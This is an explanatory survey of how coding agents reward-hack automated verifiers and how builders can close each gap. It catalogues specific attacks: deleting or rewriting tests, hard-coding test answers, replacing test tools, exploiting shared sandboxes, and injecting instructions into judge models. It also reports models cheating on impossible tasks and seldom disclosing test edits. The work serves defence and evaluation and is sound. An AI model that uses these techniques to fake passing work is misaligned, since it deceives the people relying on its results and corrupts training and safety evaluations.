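# Reward Hacking by Coding Agents: Attacks on Verifiers and How to Close Them

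## How a coding agent's work is graded, and what counts as reward hacking

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to complete a software task. Developers give these agents far more tasks than people could check by hand, so a program called the verifier usually grades the work. The verifier consists of the tests, scripts and supporting files that determine whether the work earns the reward, which is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Reward hacking is getting a passing score from the verifier without completing the task as instructed. For example, an agent can delete a failing test or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

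### From instruction to score

Suppose a coding agent is instructed to write a Python function, `is_prime(n)`, in the file `primes.py`, that returns True if the whole number n is prime and False otherwise. The agent works in a folder called its workspace, which contains an empty `primes.py` and a test file. The file has five checks, which require the function to return True for 2 and 7 and False for 1, 10 and 15. The workspace is inside a sandbox, a restricted environment (usually a container) that prevents the agent from accessing anything outside it.

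A coding agent's language model only turns text into text. A surrounding program, which *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) calls the harness, performs the actions. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as opening `primes.py`, and the harness carries it out, adds the output to the running record and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no request, and the verifier then runs.

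For this last step, Harbor, a framework for running such tasks in sandboxes, requires every task to include a test script that writes a number to a reward file. In *Meta-Task* (2026), a system in which agents write training tasks for other agents, that number is 1 or 0. The script for the prime task would run the five checks and write 1 if all of them hold. Because nobody has to open `primes.py`, the method scales but can also go wrong.

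Real tasks have the same parts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, are built from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. One group of tests fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. A second group already passes and should still pass afterward, so the verifier can detect whether the agent broke something else. Both groups are held-out tests, meaning the agent can't see them. Terminal-Bench, another standard benchmark, covers command-line work such as compiling code or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that Terminal-Bench tasks also include a reference solution showing one valid approach.

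### Where the scores go

A false pass on a benchmark overstates what a model can do. It also distorts comparisons between models. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. The error can also affect release decisions, because developers consult these scores when they judge whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the safety case for a model and skew research priorities.

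Reinforcement learning uses the score to adjust the model so that whatever earned reward becomes more likely. As Gui notes, it reinforces a shortcut just as it would a real solution. A false pass on a benchmark misinforms the people who read the result, but in training it changes the model, and rewarded cheating can spread to behaviour outside coding tasks. Benchmarks and training often share verifiers. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* shows developers how to train on Harbor task suites, so a model can learn to exploit a gap that somebody overlooked in a benchmark.

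Companies also use automated tests to help decide whether an agent's change goes into a product. If the agent cheats on those tests, the harm falls on whoever runs or maintains the code. Passing tests are a weak guarantee even when no agent cheats. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had project maintainers review agents' patches that had already passed the SWE-bench grader, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them. Maintainers can reject a patch for reasons unrelated to cheating.

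### When a verifier is hackable

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, supply a definition precise enough to build on. They write the environment, meaning everything that makes up the task and its grading, as

T<sub>t</sub> = (I, R<sub>t</sub>, V<sub>t</sub>, O<sub>t</sub>)

I is the instruction, here the request for `is_prime`. R is the runtime, meaning the sandbox, its settings and the workspace folder. V is the verifier, which consists of the test file with its five checks and the script that writes the reward. O is the output specification, the list of files that may be copied from the agent's sandbox to the verifier's. O matters when the verifier runs in its own fresh sandbox, an option Harbor (2026) introduced in May. For the prime task, the list needs only `primes.py`. If it included the whole folder, a test file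 the agent had altered would be copied too.

The subscript t marks successive versions. The task, I, has no subscript because hardening (changing a verifier and its environment so that attacks fail while honest solutions still pass) may change the other three parts but not the task. In this scheme, a verifier is hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying I. The target need not be 1. On KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, the reward reflects speed relative to a reference program, and Zeng and colleagues count an honest attempt as successful at a reward of at least 0.95 and an attack at a reward of at least 10.

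Hackability is a property of the environment and doesn't depend on what any particular agent does. The prime verifier is hackable even if every agent that encounters it solves the task honestly, because five checks cannot pin down a function over all whole numbers. Adding checks gives limited protection, since an agent that knows a fixed list of inputs can match it with a table of answers. The useful question in practice is therefore how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take.

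The idea of reward hacking predates coding agents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Amodei and colleagues (2016) for the description of reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and Krakovna and colleagues (2020) for its other name, specification gaming. It distinguishes flawed scoring rules, which need rewriting, from reasonable rules that an agent can get around, which need tighter constraints on the environment, but describes the boundary between the two as fuzzy.

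### Four results of the same task

Suppose the agent writes a loop that tries every divisor up to and including the square root of n. The function is correct for every whole number, and the verifier writes a 1. This is an honest pass, and an agent told to cheat may still produce one. Zeng and colleagues told three models to find shortcuts past the verifiers of 1,860 terminal tasks. A judge model classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks; the rest included ordinary solutions.

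If the loop stops one step early and tries only divisors smaller than the square root, the function reports the square of every prime, such as 4, 9 or 25, as prime. None of the five checks uses such a number, so the verifier writes a 1 again. The agent has made an honest mistake that the tests were too weak to catch.

In a reward hack, the agent copies the five inputs and their answers from the test file into a table instead of writing code that checks whether n is prime. `primes.py` looks n up in that table and returns False for any other number. The score is 1, but `is_prime(11)` returns False even though 11 is prime.

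The fourth result is a correct solution that the verifier rejects. If the test file also imports a helper function, `smallest_divisor`, that the instruction never mentions, a correct `primes.py` without that function fails on import. This happened in a SWE-bench task on the code checker Pylint, whose tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that appears nowhere in the problem description. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. They came from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset that engineers had already screened for such faults. The audit found material defects in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that were not in the description. Because the audit covered only problems the model had struggled with, the share of defective problems in the whole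 set may well be lower.

SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, is little better. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve found wrong acceptances or rejections in roughly a third of the trials it reviewed. Wrong rejections also encourage cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) summarises earlier benchmarks as finding that agents hacked mostly where the tests were defective, and much less on problems that were hard but well specified.

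The faulty loop and the table each earn a 1 for a wrong function, so someone has to look at how the agent got there to tell them apart. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call both kinds of pass unearned, but they call a run a violation only if its record shows a concrete mechanism for getting round the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. The table is a violation because it meets all three conditions, while the loop meets none of them.

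Applying such a test takes judgement. Two of the study's authors independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, hacks and other unearned passes, and agreed on 31. The same author was the harsher judge in every disagreement. These distinctions matter less for repairing a verifier than they may seem to. NIST argues that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood, and on that view the loop and the table spoil a benchmark score equally. The agent's intent matters when studying its behaviour or choosing a repair. The loop calls for better test inputs, while an agent that goes looking for answers may also call for changes to what it can reach.

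### Boundary cases

Reading a test file without changing it is not reward hacking, provided the task gave the agent the file. Programmers read tests to learn what a function should do. Gomez agrees, although the policy document given to some agents in the experiment forbids reading checker scripts to work out the minimum that will pass. The two positions are consistent if cheating depends on how the agent uses what it reads, so that it may read the five checks but cheats if it copies their answers into a table. Reading a file that the designer has hidden can be reward hacking in itself. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hide a solution file in text-based games and count any reading of it as a hack, because the agent then retrieves an answer it was supposed to compute.

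Correcting a wrong test is harder to classify. Suppose the test file lists 1 as a prime, and the grader runs the copy in the agent's workspace. The agent writes a correct function, changes that one line and passes. Gomez counts every such edit as a hack, and detects it by comparing a digital fingerprint of the test files before and after the run. The experiment used nine problems with known defects. Its basic prompt asked for a solution that was correct and passed all the tests, which was not always possible. Across the four main conditions, agents edited test files in 95 runs. Independent checks found a correct solution in 70 of these. In 10, the altered tests passed a wrong answer, and the other 15 fitted neither group. Only three of the 95 submissions disclosed the edit. Two Gemini models accounted for 85 of the 95 runs, so the proportions may not hold for other agents.

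For grading, an edit to a grading test should count as reward hacking unless the instruction made the agent responsible for that test. The prime task covers only `primes.py`, so the 70 runs count, even though someone who cares only about working code might accept them. Once the agent has rewritten a check, it has written part of its own verifier, and the score can't distinguish the 70 runs from the 10. An agent that finds a faulty test should report it and leave it unchanged.

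Following an ambiguous instruction literally is not a hack if an ordinary engineer could read it that way in good faith. If the prime task had said "for numbers up to 100", a table of the 25 primes in that range would be a complete solution. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, one agent wrote all seven tests its task requested but put them in a new file, although the grading rubric required an existing one. The benchmark passed the work anyway. Luo and colleagues classed the pass as unearned but attributed it to a fault in the task or its verifier, because there was no evidence that the agent had tried to get around the grading.

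An instruction can even permit the shortcut. A prompt in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) makes passing the grading script the agent's only goal and reduces the task description to "a guide". Under that wording, the five-entry table satisfies I, so it is not a hack, though the score does not show whether the agent can test for primes. The remedy is to rewrite the instruction before hardening starts, because hardening keeps the instruction fixed.

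### How much the attacker knows

How easily an agent can fool a verifier depends on what the agent can see. Zeng and colleagues test three levels of access. At the first, the agent gets the task, the working environment and an instruction to cheat, but can't see the verifier. At the second, it also gets descriptions of attacks known to work on similar verifiers. At the third, it gets the verifier's source code and the output specification instead of those descriptions. The prime task as first set up gives the agent nearly the third level, because the test file is in the workspace. Moving the file out reduces the agent's access to the first level, where it has to guess which numbers the tests use, though a table of answers for the first hundred whole numbers would be enough to pass this verifier.

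The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that earn the reward without completing the task. The figures below give this rate for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in their original state, with three attempts per task at each level.

| Attacking model | No sight of the verifier | Hints from known attacks | Full sight of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
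| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

The researchers picked tasks that a weaker model could both solve and hack, so the results can be used to compare levels of knowledge but not to estimate how common hackable tasks are. A higher level of knowledge did not always lead to more success. GPT-5.6-Sol did slightly better with hints than with the source code, while hints made no difference for Gemini and the source code more than tripled its success.

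A low rate at the first level gives little assurance if the verifier's code is public or the agent saw the material in training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or wording from the problem statement, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one case, the task description left out a parameter that the held-out tests required, but GPT-5.2 recalled it from a project's release notes without seeing the tests. Anyone who publishes a verifier, or builds one from public code, should test it against an attacker who has read the source.

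## A list of the attacks and the closure for each

A verifier's score depends on the tests, but also on the program that runs them, the software that program loads, the file that holds the result, and the sandbox settings. An agent that can change any of these may be able to raise its score without doing the task. Before hardening a verifier, its builder should list everything that affects the score, work out which items the agent can read or change, and mark any access the task doesn't require.

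### Surveying a verifier

A good way to start is to trace the score back from the reward file by identifying which program writes the file, what that program reads, and where those inputs come from. This trace leads through all four parts of the environment, from the instruction to the output specification. The table below lists the items for the prime-number task, assuming the agent has administrator rights and the verifier runs in the agent's own sandbox.

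| Item that affects the score | What the agent can do with it | What the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Read | Read |
| `primes.py` | Read and change | Read and change |
| Test file with the five checks | Read and change | Nothing |
| Script that runs the checks and writes the reward | Read and change | Nothing |
| Python, the test program and the settings files they load | Use and change | Use |
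| Reward file | Read and change | Nothing |
| Programs still running when grading starts | Leave them running | Nothing |
| Network connection | Use | Nothing |

In each of the last six rows, the agent has access it doesn't need. Running the verifier in a fresh sandbox that receives only `primes.py` would remove most of that access. The agent does need to be able to change `primes.py`, but that row still needs attention because the verifier imports the file to call `is_prime`, so anything else the agent puts there runs during grading. A survey should mark every point where the verifier runs or interprets something the agent wrote.

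The verifier in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, closes many of these gaps. It rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and ignores any prebuilt copy in the workspace. The agent's code runs under a user account that can't write the reward file or read the expected outputs, and the verifier stops the agent's processes before computing the reward. For tasks scored on speed, the verifier also builds its own timing program. A step earns zero if the build fails, if fewer test cases run than expected, or if grading takes too long, so an agent can't pass by preventing the tests from running.

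### Eight recurring flaws

Different benchmarks tend to have the same gaps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed previously reported reward hacks and earlier research on faulty benchmarks. In one case, the model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories. The researchers analyzed the root cause of each case using security engineering terms such as isolation, privilege and trust, which here means relying on something without checking it. They listed eight patterns and checked by hand that the list covered every case in their review. They acknowledge that new kinds of grading may have flaws outside the list.

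Three of the patterns concern what the agent can access. An *isolation failure* means the agent and the verifier share a sandbox or even a process, so the agent's changes can affect the grading. *Answers shipped with the test* are reference solutions the agent can access, in a local file or at a public web address. *Excessive permissions* are capabilities the task doesn't need, such as administrator rights or unrestricted internet access.

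Two patterns concern how the verifier handles the agent's output. In *remote code execution into the evaluator*, the verifier runs text from the agent as part of its own program. This can happen even when the agent has no access to the grading machine. *Trusting untrusted output* is the more general mistake of accepting a result, such as a test log or a reward file, that the agent could have written.

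The remaining three attacks concern the scoring rule. *Weak string matching* gives credit to any answer that contains the expected text, whatever else it contains. *Evaluation logic gaps* are paths through the scoring code that award credit without checking the work, for example by counting a grader crash as a pass. In *LLM-judge prompt injection*, the agent's answer contains text that the language model judging it treats as an instruction about the grade.

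Wang and colleagues turned the patterns into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no items in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, input handling, judge models, scoring, evaluation logic and sandbox permissions. For the seventh, the builder attacks the whole system before release and reviews the scoring code, asking about every input, "what if the agent controlled this?" Some items take little work, such as running an agent that gives only empty answers. Any task on which it scores above zero has a logic gap. Other items require a redesign, such as running the grading code outside the agent's container.

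An earlier list, the 43-item checklist that ddkang describes in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, puts more weight on whether the tasks are sound. It is based on 17 benchmarks and includes checks on the validity of both the task and the result, and someone hardening a verifier needs both kinds. Seven of the ten benchmarks the checklist was applied to had shortcuts or impossible tasks.

### The audit of ten benchmarks

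Checking 30 items by hand takes time and must be repeated whenever a benchmark is revised, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code) through a three-stage audit. The agent first maps how the benchmark computes its scores and where the tested agent's output enters the grading. It then searches for each of the eight patterns, with help from programs that scan for code constructs known to be dangerous. Those programs often miss logic errors, so the agent must also read the code. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, without modifying it beforehand, and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

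BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks in the audit. On nine of them, the exploits earned passing scores on about 90% or more of the tasks without solving any. On AgentBench, a collection of different kinds of tasks, the exploit worked on only one kind and passed 300 of 903 tasks. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output were each among the main flaws of four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, restored the original test files before grading but kept other files the agent had added, so one small added file could change every reported result to a pass.

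The audit listed 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or a whole benchmark, so the count is a poor measure of the damage. Flaws in code execution or scoring logic were common, but an attacker usually had to adapt the exploit to each task. Isolation failures were rarer, but a single one could expose every task to attack. A builder with limited time should look for benchmark-wide flaws first.

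The evidence is stronger for the main flaws than for the total of 219. BenchJack proved the main ones by running exploits, but it identified many of the others by reading the code, and some may be harmless unless combined with another flaw. The audit also doesn't measure how often models cheat. Wang and colleagues point out that a model might struggle to construct some of these exploits during a real run.

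### What repairs achieved

The researchers then gave a second coding agent the exploits and the lists of flaws and had it repair each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. When BenchJack looked for new exploits, the results were much less encouraging for most of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks hacked before repair | Tasks hacked by a new attack after repair |
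|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | Network management | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Bug fixes and features | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 33% | 15% |
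| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 100% | 6% |

Nearly all the closures would have looked successful if tested only against the old exploits. A test of a closure has to include an attacker who knows about it and can try something else.

Wang and colleagues found that the source of the grader's data best predicted whether a repair would last. Repairs tended to hold when the data came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. In FrontierSWE, Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, the agent and the verifier shared a container, and patches to the code could not separate them. Filters that blocked or deleted suspicious files by name, location or size also failed, because they covered only the forms of an attack that the repairer had thought of, and the next attack took another form.

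SWE-bench Pro contrasts with SWE-bench Verified. The repair to Pro made the grading files read-only, sent test results to a separate folder, cut off network access and moved the program that interprets the results out of the container. The new attack passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks, almost two thirds, and none of the 465 tasks in other languages. Its overall success rate was 23%, but the repair worked well for the other languages and poorly for Python, where the agent's code could still interfere with the test program.

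In AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena, the grader had been executing text from the agent it was grading. The repairing agent replaced that step with code that accepts only a few expected forms, such as a list of plain values, which closed this route of attack. In NetArena, the repaired grader restricted what the agent's code could do but still ran it inside its own process, and a new attack succeeded.

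The researchers then put four benchmarks through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The first repair had worked best on these four, so the result doesn't apply to benchmarks with a shared container. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit. Claude Code was both attacker and repairer, so a different or stronger model might still find one.

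Wang and colleagues report how many attacks succeeded after repair but don't report benign solve rates (the share of honest attempts that the verifier accepts). At least two of the repairs probably lower those rates. In MLE-bench, a submission must now beat the gold-medal threshold instead of just matching it. One competition has a threshold of 1.0, the score of a perfect submission, so a perfect honest model would get silver. In OSWorld, the repair gives zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the machine the agent controls. This stops the agent from supplying both its own answer and the expected one, but an honest agent also gets zero. Part of the fall in OSWorld's hack rate may therefore come from tasks that no agent can pass.

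### Flaws in verifiers and conduct of agents

BenchJack's list describes what verifiers allow. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba instead listed what agents do. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team reviewed records of agents working on tasks built from changes to GitHub projects, and defined seven suspect behaviours:

- retrieving a ready-made solution, such as the original fix;
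- searching outside sources for information about the fix;
- searching the local project history for it;
- altering test settings, CI files or other parts of the grading setup;
- altering tests or their expected outputs;
- writing code that suits only the visible tests;
- deciding what to submit by reasoning about how the grader works.

(CI, or continuous integration, is the automated pipeline that builds and tests each proposed change to a repository.)

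The two lists largely overlap. The first three behaviours work when the agent can reach the answers, which is one of BenchJack's patterns. Altering tests or settings works only if the verifier uses the altered copies, so it depends on an isolation failure or on trust in untrusted output. Code that works only on the visible tests passes because those tests check too little. BenchJack's closest pattern is a gap in the evaluation logic.

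Other entries appear in only one list. The Qwen list leaves out judge models and weak string matching, probably because its tasks use a script that runs tests and reports a pass or a failure. It also leaves out excessive permissions, since an unused permission doesn't show up in an agent's behaviour. BenchJack's list has no entry for an agent's reasoning about the grader, which no change to the verifier can remove.

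These differences arise because one list classifies flaws and the other classifies behaviours. An auditor can find a flaw by reading the code before any agent has run, but a suspect behaviour appears only in the record of a run and may be innocent. Programmers often read a project's history, for instance. One of the Qwen team's examples of tampering with tests is an agent that saved a bug-reproduction script in the project's test folder. The team flags this because the file might affect grading, even if the agent only wanted to understand the bug. The list of flaws is therefore more useful for building a verifier, and the list of behaviours for monitoring agents. The Qwen team argues that monitoring remains necessary because hardening the starting environment can't fully prevent an agent from looking for solutions elsewhere.

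Some lists are much more detailed. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents TRACE, a dataset that distinguishes 54 kinds of reward hack in ten categories. That detail is useful for testing detectors, but someone fixing a verifier needs less of it because many of the kinds have the same fix.

### Six classes of attack

The table below groups attacks by the change that stops them, which suits someone repairing a verifier. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The last row concerns tasks in which the agent writes tests and a program scores their quality, often by counting how many mutants (copies of a program with a small deliberate fault) they detect.

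| Class of attack | Trust that the attack abuses | Main closure | What the closure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests changed or coded around | The tests are the original ones, and code that passes them is correct | Grade with a protected copy of the tests, including held-out tests with varied inputs | Wrong code that the held-out tests also fail to catch |
| Test runner or its software altered | The software that runs the tests and reports the results is genuine | Run the verifier in a fresh sandbox that receives only listed outputs | Submitted code that interferes while the verifier runs it, and output lists that are too broad |
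| Pipeline and merge rules altered | A proposed change can't alter the checks that decide whether to accept it | Keep pipeline files and merge rules outside the agent's control, and require separate approval for changes to them | Scripts in the repository that the protected pipeline still runs, and careless approvals |
| Answers found | The agent had to work out the solution | Remove solutions and later project history from the sandbox, and restrict the network | Answers the model remembers from training or can reconstruct from permitted material |
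| Excess permissions used | The agent uses its access only for the task | Apply least privilege to accounts, files, credentials and the network | Misuse of permissions that the task does require |
| Test-quality scores gamed | A high score means that the tests would catch real faults | Score the tests on hidden mutants, and require them to accept a correct program | Real faults that differ from the mutants |

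Neither BenchJack's list nor the Qwen team's has a separate entry for gaming test-quality scores. In most of the tasks they studied, tests check the agent's work, whereas here the agent writes the tests. Judge injection and weak string matching have no separate rows because they mainly affect verifiers that grade written answers.

### Why one closure rarely suffices

A verifier usually relies on several of these kinds of trust at once, and the agent needs only one of them to fail, so a single task can belong to several classes. Zeng and colleagues describe a task from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, that asked agents to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it without a working display by installing packages that had the right names but did nothing, starting a process that only looked like the display server, or replacing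 the tool that reports the resolutions. Replacing the tool attacks software the verifier depends on, while the fake packages and the fake process exploit shallow checks. Closing one of these attacks may leave the others open.

A single run often fits more than one category of attack. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 3,632 successful hacks from the 1,860-task audit by Zeng and colleagues into eleven categories, with 6,447 labels in all, or about 1.8 per hack. The most frequent label, on 2,243 runs, was for solutions that passed every test without implementing any real logic. Only 428 runs were labeled as replacing or patching system tools. The agents were told to cheat, so these proportions may not match what agents do unprompted. They still suggest that protecting the test software would leave many of these hacks possible. *Terminal Wrench* also notes that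 the exploits are specific to individual tasks, which makes them harder to fix than a flaw in a shared grading system.

Flaws can also reinforce one another. An open network connection does little for a cheating agent unless there is something useful to download. The repair to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the agent could still download public competition data and match it to the test questions. The new attack passed 74 of 75 competitions, as many as before. Closing this route would require fixing two classes of flaw together, by restricting the agent's network access and using test data that nobody can match to public records.

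Separation, which means grading in a fresh sandbox that receives only listed outputs, is a strong closure but does not stop every attack. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Zeng and colleagues, separation cut Claude Opus 5's success rate with hints from 95.4% to 18.3%. When the model could see the full source code, the rate hardly changed and was still 96.1% after separation. Separation blocked many of the known routes, but a model that could read the checks found weaknesses in the checks themselves or in the list of files passed to them. A builder should therefore repeat the survey after each repair and include the code that the repair added.

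## Tests that are deleted, weakened or coded around

The simplest attacks need no knowledge of the grading software, because the agent changes only the tests or its own code. Suppose the agent's `is_prime` wrongly returns True for 15, so one of the five checks fails. The agent could delete that check or mark it as skipped. It could loosen the check to accept any answer, or change the expected answer from False to True. It could also leave the test file alone and add a line to `primes.py` that returns False whenever n is 15. Programmers call this special-casing. The check then passes, but the function may still report 21 as prime. The five-entry table described earlier special-cases every visible test.

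Coding agents delete, weaken or code around tests in everyday use. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. *EPISTEME* (2026) separates tampering with a test file from tailoring code to a faulty test, and a program can check for both without a judge model. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because protecting the test file stops only the tampering.

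### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Counting hacks on an ordinary benchmark requires reading the records of the runs. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by taking tasks from two existing benchmarks and using a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In their example, a function should check whether a number is prime, but the altered test passes only if the function returns False for 7, so the agent adds a line to return that answer. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent can't pass honestly, so any pass counts as a violation and the ideal score is zero.

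The researchers made two versions of each task. The one-off version changes a single expected value. The conflicting version adds a second check with a different expected answer for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both checks. The researchers used 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems that each need one function, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered tests that passed with the original fix or with the code unchanged. Agents could edit the test files and had several attempts, with feedback on what had failed.

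Newer models have since replaced all the models in that study. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench version on three more recent Claude models. The table shows results for one-off tasks.

| Model | Altered tasks from | Share passed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 76% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | SWE-bench | 70% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
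| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench | 48% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3 | SWE-bench | 39% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 2.9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench | 43% | Ghosh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench | 5.6% | Ghosh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench | 3.3% | Ghosh |

The two sets of LiveCodeBench results aren't directly comparable, because Ghosh gave the agents tools and GPT-5 had none in that test. Still, newer models continue to cheat on impossible tasks. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6-Sol on SWE-bench tasks altered in the same style. In Anthropic's tests with impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%, according to the online summary *Reward Hacking*.

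The method of cheating varied by developer. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing and two less obvious tricks: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and counting calls so as to answer the same input differently the second time. In Ghosh's experiments, all 55 passes on impossible tasks came from special-casing, and no model passed a conflicting task. In 16 of the 55, the model wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before any test had run, rather than as a last resort.

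These rates describe what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, so they don't estimate how often agents cheat on sound tasks. Tasks that cannot be passed honestly are not rare, however, since OpenAI found many defective tests in both versions of SWE-bench. The rule that every pass is a violation is less exact for SWE-bench than for LiveCodeBench. Biyani and Dvijotham found that 51 of their 349 altered SWE-bench tests concern behaviour that the task description never specifies. An agent that passes one of those tests may not be contradicting its instructions.

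### Features that work separately but not together

With sound tasks, a builder needs to know how far a passing score overstates the work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure this with 30 large programming tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. Each task has two test suites. The visible suite, which the agent can run as it works, checks each feature separately. The held-out suite combines features. For a database, visible tests might join two tables or group results, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The task specification requires these combinations, and a reference solution passes both suites, so a complete honest solution should too. The researchers define the gap as

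Δ = s<sub>val</sub> − s<sub>test</sub>

where s<sub>val</sub> is the share of visible tests passed and s<sub>test</sub> is the share of held-out tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results differed widely. Runs using Claude Code, for example, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and held-out results. Gaps were larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten stay below, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, though. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gaps grow with length because the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of single-feature tests.

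On SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same. *Chasing the Public Score* (ICML 2026) reports the opposite trend. In that study, users repeatedly pressed 13 coding agents to raise a visible score on machine-learning tasks, and the workspace contained the answers to the visible evaluation. Agents took shortcuts in 403 of 1,326 runs, and stronger models did so more often. The findings are compatible because the SpecBench gap includes every feature that a weak model failed to build properly, while the other study counts only shortcuts.

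The most extreme SpecBench case was a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up the answers and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the run kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher. Choosing among attempts by visible score can therefore favour a hack over a genuine solution.

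### Why a gap does not prove cheating

The gap depends heavily on the choice of tests, as the prime task shows. Suppose the builder writes two held-out suites of 20 numbers each, none of which are among the five visible inputs. Suite A has ten primes, five squares of primes and five other composite numbers. Suite B has two primes, 15 squares of primes and three other composites. The faulty loop from earlier gets only the squares wrong, and the lookup table gets only the primes wrong. On suite A, the loop's gap is 5/5 − 15/20 = 0.25, or 25 points.

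| Submission | Visible tests passed | Suite A passed | Gap on A | Suite B passed | Gap on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Loop that stops too early | 100% | 75% | 25 | 25% | 75 |
| Five-entry table | 100% | 50% | 50 | 90% | 10 |
| Empty file | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The cheat has the larger gap on suite A, but the honest mistake has the larger gap on suite B. The empty file has no gap, so a builder should always report both pass rates along with the difference between them.

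A real gap between visible and held-out test results can also have an innocent cause. One SpecBench database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found few deliberate exploits among the programs they classified.

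SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a well-known test collection that contains only valid ones. An agent's own tests can mislead in the same way. In the benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend software in stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, its code also passed the hidden tests for the new features only 52.7% of the time.

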